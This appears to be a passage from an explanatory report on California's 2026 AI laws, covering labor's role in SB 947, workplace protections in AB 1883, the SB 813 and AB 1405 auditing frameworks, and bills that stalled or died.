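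The California Federation of Labor Unions opposed SB 1248 and, a few months later, sponsored SB 947. Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* that the governor had vetoed a predecessor of SB 947 in 2025, and that labor leaders made clear his decisions on a group of AI bills would affect their support for a presidential run. People in prison and people claiming unemployment benefits have no comparable leverage. The governor also signed AB 1883, which Alajaji (2026), in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, lists with SB 947 as a new protection against automated decisions and surveillance at work.

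Two more new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with AI auditing. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations to assess the safety risks of AI systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it "first-in-the-nation", while WilmerHale counts California as the third state with such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia. Neither description mentions requiring state agencies to have their own scoring tools audited. The laws could still help indirectly if they produce qualified auditors whom an agency could hire to check a fraud or risk score.

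AB 302 seems to have remained unchanged through 2026. SB 719, which would have extended the yearly reports, passed the Senate on 26 January, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 719*, but legislators later turned it into the bill on connected cars. AB 1018 and SB 1248 died when the two-year session ended, so their supporters will have to introduce new bills and persuade a new governor to sign them.
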